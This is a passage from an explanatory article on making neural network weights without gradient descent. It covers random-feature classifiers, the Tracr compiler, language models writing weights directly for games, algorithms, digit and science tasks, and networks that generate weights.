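Every ROCKET variant outranked all six networks trained from scratch, the best of which was SoftShape. The best pretrained model beat the ROCKET variants, and Liu and colleagues' method improved that model further by adding features from ROCKET-style filters. Ranks don't show how large the differences in accuracy are.

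### When the advantage disappears

Random features suit differential equations unusually well. Many solutions are smooth, and the inputs are often just position and time. In so few dimensions, Barron's bounds give little reason to expect much gain from training the features. The equation also supplies unlimited exact training conditions, so the optimiser limits the precision. Solving for the output weights instead of training them by gradient descent removes that limit.

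Measurement noise would cancel most of the gain. Fitting 1,500 output weights to 12,000 measurements with 1% noise leaves an error of about 0.01 × √(1,500/12,000), or 0.35%, even if the solver is exact. A trained network with an optimisation error of 0.05% would then be about as accurate as a solver accurate to seven digits.

Time-series classification meets few of these conditions. The series can have hundreds of values, the target is a class label, and real signals are noisy. Random filters do well there mainly because the datasets are small. In *MONSTER*, Dempster, Foumani and colleagues (2025) report that the median training set in the main archives' single-channel collection has 217 examples, which is too few for a flexible network to learn reliable filters. If their explanation is right, trained networks should do better than random filters on larger datasets.

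Dempster and colleagues tested seven methods on 29 datasets with about 10,000 to 59 million series. Hydra, the random-filter method, had an average error of 22.7%. ConvTran, a trained network that combines convolutions with attention, averaged 19.5% and was more accurate than Hydra on 23 of the 29 datasets. H-InceptionTime, an ensemble of trained convolutional networks, averaged 19.7% and was more accurate than Hydra on 24. On one set of satellite measurements, they also measured how error changed as the training set grew. A single layer of random filters was more accurate with few examples, but a trained two-layer network overtook it as the number grew.

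Size alone doesn't decide every case. Hydra still beat FCN, a simpler trained convolutional network, on 16 of the 29 datasets, and it trained on all of them in 48 minutes, while ConvTran took more than five days. Quant had the lowest average error, 18.8%. It computes fixed summaries of each series and passes them to an ensemble of decision trees. Like Hydra, Quant computes its features without using the labels, but fitting the trees determines which features to use and how to combine them, without gradient descent.

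## Weights written by compilers and language models

People can fit a network with random features using only examples or an equation, without knowing how to do the task. Someone who already knows a procedure for the task can skip the fitting and write the weights directly. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts did this in the 1940s for small networks that compute logical functions, and the two-unit XOR network described earlier is another example. For longer procedures, people use a compiler to produce the weights.

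### A compiler for transformers

RASP is a small programming language whose operations all correspond to something a transformer layer can do. Weiss and colleagues published it in 2021, and in 2023 Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which turns RASP programs into transformer weights. This program computes, at each position of a text, the fraction of letters up to that point that are an x:

```
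is_x = (tokens == "x")
earlier = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(earlier, is_x)
```

For each position, `select` picks that position and all earlier ones, and `aggregate` averages `is_x` over them. For the text "x a c x", the results are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Tracr reserves separate places in the list for each variable. If the text has at most four letters, all of them a, c or x, the program needs nine places, leaving aside some bookkeeping. Three mark the letter, four mark the position, one holds `is_x` and one holds the fraction. The embedding table fills in the letter and the position, and the layers do the rest:

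1. A ReLU unit copies the place for the letter x into the place for `is_x`, which then holds 1, 0, 0 and 1 at the four positions.
2. An attention head gives each position a score for every position it could look at, 100 for itself and earlier ones and 0 for later ones. Attention turns scores into shares proportional to e^score. At the third position, the scores 100, 100, 100 and 0 give shares of ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and about 10⁻⁴⁴.
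3. The head multiplies `is_x` by these shares, adds up the products and writes the sum into the last place. At the third position the sum is ⅓.

The answer is exact, apart from rounding, for every text of this kind, and nobody has to collect examples. The network can't handle texts longer than the length chosen at the start, because they need more places for positions.

Compiling can also work where training usually fails. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* cites work on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. A minimal convolutional network can run the game exactly, but networks that size rarely learn to do so by gradient descent.

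### Game-playing networks from GPT-6 Astra

Someone has to write a program in RASP before Tracr can compile it. On 2 November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model made by OpenAI, could write working networks from the rules of a game. They called this weight-space programming. The games came from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games on a 10-by-10 grid. Astra received a game's rules and source code, along with the shape of a network with two hidden layers and all weights set to zero. It had to return all the weights in a single reply, without running any code.

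Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, starting the day after the original appeared. The table gives average points per game. The original figures come from *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier's (2026) critical review of the claims. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method that improves a network by gradient descent as it plays.

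| Game | Astra, original | Astra, replication | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517 | 514, 550 and 307 | 25 |
| Asterix | 53 | 66 | 55 |
| Seaquest | 53 | 26 | 89 |

The PPO scores come from the MIT group's own training runs, and the Breakout run was probably badly tuned. Goworek and colleagues cite a 2024 result of 679 points for a well-tuned PPO, although the scoring may differ. Astra's networks beat a weak baseline by a wide margin on Breakout, roughly equalled PPO on Asterix and lost to it on Seaquest.

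Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra for networks for mirrored and upside-down Breakout, versions that exist nowhere else. These networks averaged 515 points, while the network for the ordinary game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on the same two versions, so Astra wasn't recalling a Breakout network from its training data.

The Breakout network in the original post uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights and 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. None of the weights that matter connect to the bricks. The largest weights equal 1,000, so the units in the second layer are either fully on or fully off. In a network trained with PPO, nearly all the weights are nonzero, half are smaller than 0.08 and none reaches 9.

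Such a network is a program in another format, and one can recover the program. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights and the game's source code to two models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each separately for equivalent Python code. Neither model was allowed to run the network. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested, and both averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games, the same as the network.

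### What the critics accept

Maier objected that the MIT experiments lacked an obvious baseline, the same strategy written as ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues added that comparison, and every model they tested scored higher with a Python program than with a network. Astra's networks scored only half to two-thirds as high as its programs. Older models could already write good programs but not good networks. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, while its networks scored about 31.

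Maier also noted that the MIT group generated only one network for each game. The same applies to their most ambitious test, a network of 1.5 million weights for Go on a 9-by-9 board. Astra could write code for this task. Without running its network, it produced one that won 54% to 55% of 2,000 games against each of two small networks trained with PPO, but only 26% to 43% against a PPO network of its own size. When Astra could run the network 50 times while designing it, the written network won 70% to 79% of games against the PPO network of the same size. Nobody tested it against an established Go program.

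Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, compares language models' ability to write weights to writing machine code by hand. He finds it impressive, but argues that training is the practical way to produce weights, just as compiling source code is the practical way to produce machine code. He adds that people already knew how to express a simple program as a network. Matthew Honnibal, whose critique Goworek and colleagues cite, called the original post misleading because it described experiments with very different access to tools as the same "native" skill. His criticism is more about reading and editing weights than writing new networks.

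Maier and Goedecke both accept that the networks work, and the mirrored games rule out simple copying. Their criticisms are more about whether the result is useful than whether it is true. A language model can now produce weights from an informal description, so nobody has to write a RASP program for a compiler, but the resulting network is usually worse than the program it encodes.

### Tasks with a known procedure

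In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had language models write code that sets every weight of a transformer for 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication, sorting and edit distance (the fewest changes that turn one word into another). The models revised the code 30 to 50 times based on the transformer's score on 200 examples, without any fitting. All 26 runs with Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% on 2,000 new examples.

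The network for the greatest common divisor shows how little it can take. Any common divisor of A and B also divides their difference, so one can replace the pair (A, B) by (|A − B|, min(A, B)) again and again until it becomes (g, 0), where g is the answer. Three ReLU units are enough for one replacement:

|A − B| = ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A) and min(A, B) = ReLU(A) − ReLU(A − B)

Starting from 12 and 18, the pairs are (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), and further rounds change nothing. The written network repeats one block of three ReLU units 1,000 times with the same weights. The pair 999 and 1 needs exactly 1,000 rounds, so the network is correct for every pair of numbers up to 999 but would give the wrong answer for 5,000 and 1. A perfect score on test examples therefore doesn't guarantee that a written network is right outside the range its author intended.

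Much of the work went into making the networks smaller. The smallest perfect network for a task had a median of 166 weights when written by Opus 5.5, 41,600 when written by the smaller Sonnet 5.5, and 100,000 when written by Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the three models. In a readability check, Opus 5.5 described each network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from the description. All the rebuilt networks for the algorithmic tasks were also perfect.

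*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) scored several language models from 0 to 1 on 42 tasks, six of which require writing a network from scratch, such as a player for Breakout or Go. On these six, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.863, Opus 5.5 scored 0.829 and DeepSeek v4-flash scored 0.000. Across all kinds of task, including repairing and compressing existing networks, Opus 5.5 scored 0.535. GPT-6.1 Sol ran on only 38 of the tasks, where it scored 0.568 and Opus 5.5 scored 0.546. All scores are lower bounds, because Marasini and colleagues gave zero to every run their checks flagged and had not yet reviewed the flagged runs. The gap of about 0.03 between GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 on the writing tasks is weak evidence of a real difference, since there were only six tasks and one or two attempts at each.

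The 20 unpublished games in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* are a harder test, because the language models couldn't have seen solutions to them. The models read each game's source code and some of its levels, and the networks then had to play new levels. The table covers the four strongest language models, which received feedback on their attempts, and compares them with training:

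| Player | New levels solved |
|---|---|
| Python program by a language model | 97–100% |
| Network whose shape the language model chose | 68–90% |
| Written weights in a fixed network of 57,289 weights | 33–56% |
| The same fixed network, trained on the levels shown | at most 11% |
| The same fixed network, trained on the new levels as well | 90% |

The last row shows that the fixed network has the capacity to do better than it did with the written weights. The row above it reflects a difference in information, since only the language models had the games' rules. A language model wrote a successful network only for games that it could also solve with a program. On the fixed network, a model's first attempt solved at least half of the new levels in 19 cases, and in all 19 the model's first Python program for that game did too.

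Fine-tuning the written networks by gradient descent, using PPO, cut their success in these games from 50% to 1%. Random noise as small as one part in ten million of the typical weight size lowered success from 51% to 31%, and one part in ten thousand lowered it to 5%. A likely reason is that the fixed network applies one block 128 times, so an error that grows by 10% on each pass ends up about 200,000 times larger. When asked to, two language models could write weights that resist such noise, but PPO still ruined them because its first update was then 10 to 100 times larger.

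Gradient descent did no better with the network shapes that Astra had designed. Starting from ordinary random weights, it reached 1%, compared with 89% for Astra's weights. Many of these networks consist of hard switches, whose slopes are zero, so the gradient gives no direction for changing the weights.

### Tasks without one

Nobody has a short set of rules that tells a handwritten 4 from a 9. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that classifies handwritten digits, under the same conditions as for the games and without access to any images. Astra's three networks averaged 49.6% accuracy on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, the standard dataset for this task. A classifier that compares an image with the average image of each digit reached 82.0%, and a network of the same shape trained on 60,000 images reached 96.7%.

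Astra designed detectors for strokes and loops and matched their outputs against several imagined variants of each digit. The resulting classifier recognised 0s and 1s well, but only 17% to 23% of the 9s. Guessing gives 10%, so general knowledge of what digits look like helps, but less than averaging the examples, which is one of the simplest formulas for setting weights from data.

Feedback from the training images closes most of this gap. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the 5,994 weights of a small convolutional network for the same task. After each of 50 attempts, the model received the network's error and accuracy on 10,000 training images and a table of which digits the network had confused. The three runs reached 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% accuracy on the test images, about as good as Adam after 50 gradient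 steps.

The run that reached 91.3% began with hand-drawn templates at 71%. By step 18 it had corner detectors and was at 83%. It then used many attempts to measure the training images through its own network, and rebuilding the classifier from those measurements at step 31 raised it to 89%. Toumbourou likens the result to the hand-designed digit recognisers of the 1990s. The final weights depend on 10,000 labelled images and on repeated corrections to reduce error, so the method is closer to a derivative-free search than to compiling. All three runs were still improving when they stopped, and 50 steps of Adam on a network this small take seconds.

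Raw photographs are harder still. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, networks written by Claude Opus 5.5 for CIFAR-10 reached only 21% to 28% accuracy. Random features with a solved output layer reached 40.6% on the same dataset in the Forward Projection experiments described earlier. Written weights do worse on images because the weight on a single pixel has no meaning that a writer could put into words.

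*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) reports the same divide in a benchmark with 126 scored attempts by Astra at constructing weights. Astra passed all 85 attempts in which the specification determined the right answer, and 19 of the 41 tested on real photographs it hadn't seen. In most of those 41, Astra had to construct a new output layer for a trained network, for instance one that merges two similar dog breeds into a single class.

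Astra often got such merged classes wrong by averaging the two breeds' output weights. Suppose the weights are (4, 0) for one breed and (0, 4) for the other, and a photograph of the first breed has the features (1, 0). The first breed's original score is 4. The averaged weights (2, 2) give a score of 2, so an unrelated class with a score of 3 wins. Taking the larger weight in each place gives (4, 4) and restores the score of 4. Astra's averages failed on all ten networks, while taking the larger weights passed on eight.

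Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani had other models repeat 30 attempts on which Astra had done badly, covering all kinds of work on weights. Astra had passed 13 of them, and its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 29. Because the researchers chose attempts that had gone badly for Astra, the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two models over the whole benchmark.

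### Knowledge instead of procedures

Some tasks depend mainly on facts, and a language model knows many facts. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* tests this on the ARC science questions for schoolchildren, which have four options each, so guessing scores 25%:

| Model | Labelled questions used | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer transformer, trained from random weights | 3,358 | 3.33 million | 29.8% |
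| Best small network, trained from random weights | 3,358 | 3.34 million | 32.7% |
| Two-layer transformer, written by Opus 5.5 | 10 | up to 3.96 million | 36.1% |
| Table of facts, designed and written by Opus 5.5 | 10 | 3.35 million | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, pretrained and then fine-tuned | 3,358 | 752 million | 82.1% |

When Opus 5.5 could choose its own design, it used a sparse table instead of a transformer. It wrote plain sentences and converted each into one row of the table, whose columns stand for concepts. To answer "Which adaptation helps a bird fly?", the resulting model multiplies how well a row matches the question by how well that row matches an option. The row for "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly" matches both the question and the option "hollow bones", so it scores 70. The best rows for the other three options score 13 to 22.

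The comparison holds the number of weights fixed at about 3.3 million, but the sources of information differ greatly. The trained networks were given only 3,358 questions, far too little text to learn school science from, while Opus 5.5 had learned it in pretraining. Most of the table's accuracy comes from its sentences, since an ordinary keyword search over the text written for such tables scores 48.4%. Opus 5.5 put the same sort of facts into its transformers, but they scored 8 points lower on average than a keyword search over their own text. Writing the table cost $144 in language model fees.

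The pretrained network is far more accurate than any written one. Even the best of the written models reach only 38% to 39% on the harder questions, which make up about a third of the test. The written models store facts but don't combine them in a chain of reasoning. Without changes, they do no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

Prior knowledge helps most when labelled examples are scarce. On sorting news articles by topic, where single words often reveal the topic, networks that Opus 5.5 wrote without any data reached about 84%. Gradient descent from random weights needed thousands of labelled articles to match them, and with 100 articles it reached at most 63.6%. Gradient descent on the same 100 articles, starting from a written network, reached up to 84.7%. Further training improved these written weights very little, but it did not damage them as it did those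 of the game players.

A procedure for learning from examples can be short even when the examples follow no simple rule. *Weights & Caches* (2026) applies this idea to nanoTabPFN, a tabular foundation model like those described earlier, with 3.7 million weights. Starting from zeros and without access to any dataset, Astra filled in about 15,500 of the weights (0.42%). The resulting network weighs the evidence from each column by how well that column predicts the label, then corrects the result using similar rows. Its predictions were comparable to those of the pretrained version. As with the algorithmic tasks, Astra implemented a known procedure, in this case a statistical one.

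### Tables counted from text

A language model needs more information about which words follow which than anyone could write by hand, but a program can collect it by counting. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim had the language model Gemini 4 Neon design a compiler that turns 31.8 billion tokens of text into sparse tables. If "New York" occurs 1,000 times in the text and "City" follows it 300 times, a table can give "City" a score based on 0.3 after "New York". The compiled model has eighteen sources of predictions. Five use the last one to five tokens, and others use earlier tokens with gaps, groups of synonyms, associations between concepts, written rules or the current document.

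The tables take up 8 gigabytes, over 97% of the model's storage, and gradient descent never changed them. The rest is a transformer with 103 million weights, trained by gradient descent on a further 10 billion tokens. It reads the tables at every position and learns how heavily to weight each source.

On new documents, the model reached a perplexity of 46.4, about as uncertain as someone choosing among 46 equally likely words. The same transformer without tables, trained on the same 10 billion tokens, reached 52.1. Kim estimates that getting this improvement by training alone would take a network about 1.5 times as large. Average accuracy on ten language tasks rose by 1.2 percentage points.

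These frozen weights contain information about language, unlike the frozen random layers that left transformers far behind on children's stories. The two models have the same number of trained weights and training tokens, but the version with tables also draws on about four times as much text and has more than 30 times the storage. The gain is therefore evidence that counting takes little computation to make use of extra text and memory, but it doesn't show that counts can replace a trained network. Kim's results improve with every doubling of the table size, with no sign of levelling off, but the part of the model that combines the predictions still has to learn by gradient descent.

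### Networks that generate weights

A network can also learn to produce weights for other networks. DeepWeightFlow, a 2026 generator from the Neural Dynamics Group, learns from networks already trained by gradient descent. It treats all the weights of one network as a single list w. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, like the two versions of the XOR network, so the method first puts the units of all the networks into a matching order.

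The generator then learns by flow matching. It receives a point (1 − t)r + tw on the straight line between a list of random numbers r and a list of trained weights w, with t between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the direction w − r. To make a new network, the sampling procedure starts from fresh random numbers at t = 0 and follows the predicted directions in small steps until t = 1. The result is a full set of weights, but gradient descent trained both the generator and the networks in the collection.

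*Position*, a paper that argues for treating trained weights as data to generate, reports that generated weights often match fine-tuning while adapting a model with orders of magnitude less compute. That figure leaves out the compute needed to build the generator. Suppose a generator learns from 100 trained networks and its own training takes as much compute as training 100 more. Even if generating weights took no compute, the generator would save compute only after replacing more than 200 training runs. This could be worthwhile for a company that adapts one model to thousands of customers, but somebody who needs a single network would use 200 times as much compute as training it directly.

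Training a generator isn't always necessary. Li, Xu and colleagues, in *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space*, trained one network to output the weights of another that computes (a + b) mod p for any prime p the user names. For whole numbers a and b below p, with s = a + b, these weights have a formula:

(a + b) mod p = s − p·[ReLU(s − p + 1) − ReLU(s − p)]

The bracket is 1 if s is at least p and 0 otherwise. With p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the formula gives 9 − 7·(3 − 2) = 2. Because the right answer is known, the task can test a generator but can't show that one is needed. Zhang and colleagues aim *Program-as-Weights* at jobs for which nobody has such a formula, like flagging the important lines in a log file or repairing malformed data.

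When a trained model produces a network's weights, the training may only have moved to an earlier stage, depending on what that model contributes. This is true of DeepWeightFlow, whose generated weights get their accuracy from the trained networks in the collection. Breakout doesn't depend on earlier training in any important sense, because although gradient descent produced Astra, Astra contributed a strategy that a person could write in a few lines, and Tracr shows that turning such a strategy into weights requires no trained model. The science questions are an intermediate case, since Opus 5.5 learned its facts by gradient descent, but a person with a textbook could type in the same sentences. For the digits, the trained networks' advantage came from the images, and Astra's own training gave it no substitute for them.

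The cost of training the language model is spread across so many uses that one Breakout network accounts for almost none of it. The network does account for the cost of the reasoning used to write its weights. Goworek and colleagues suspect that, for networks as small as those tested so far, having a language model write the weights may cost more than training them from scratch.
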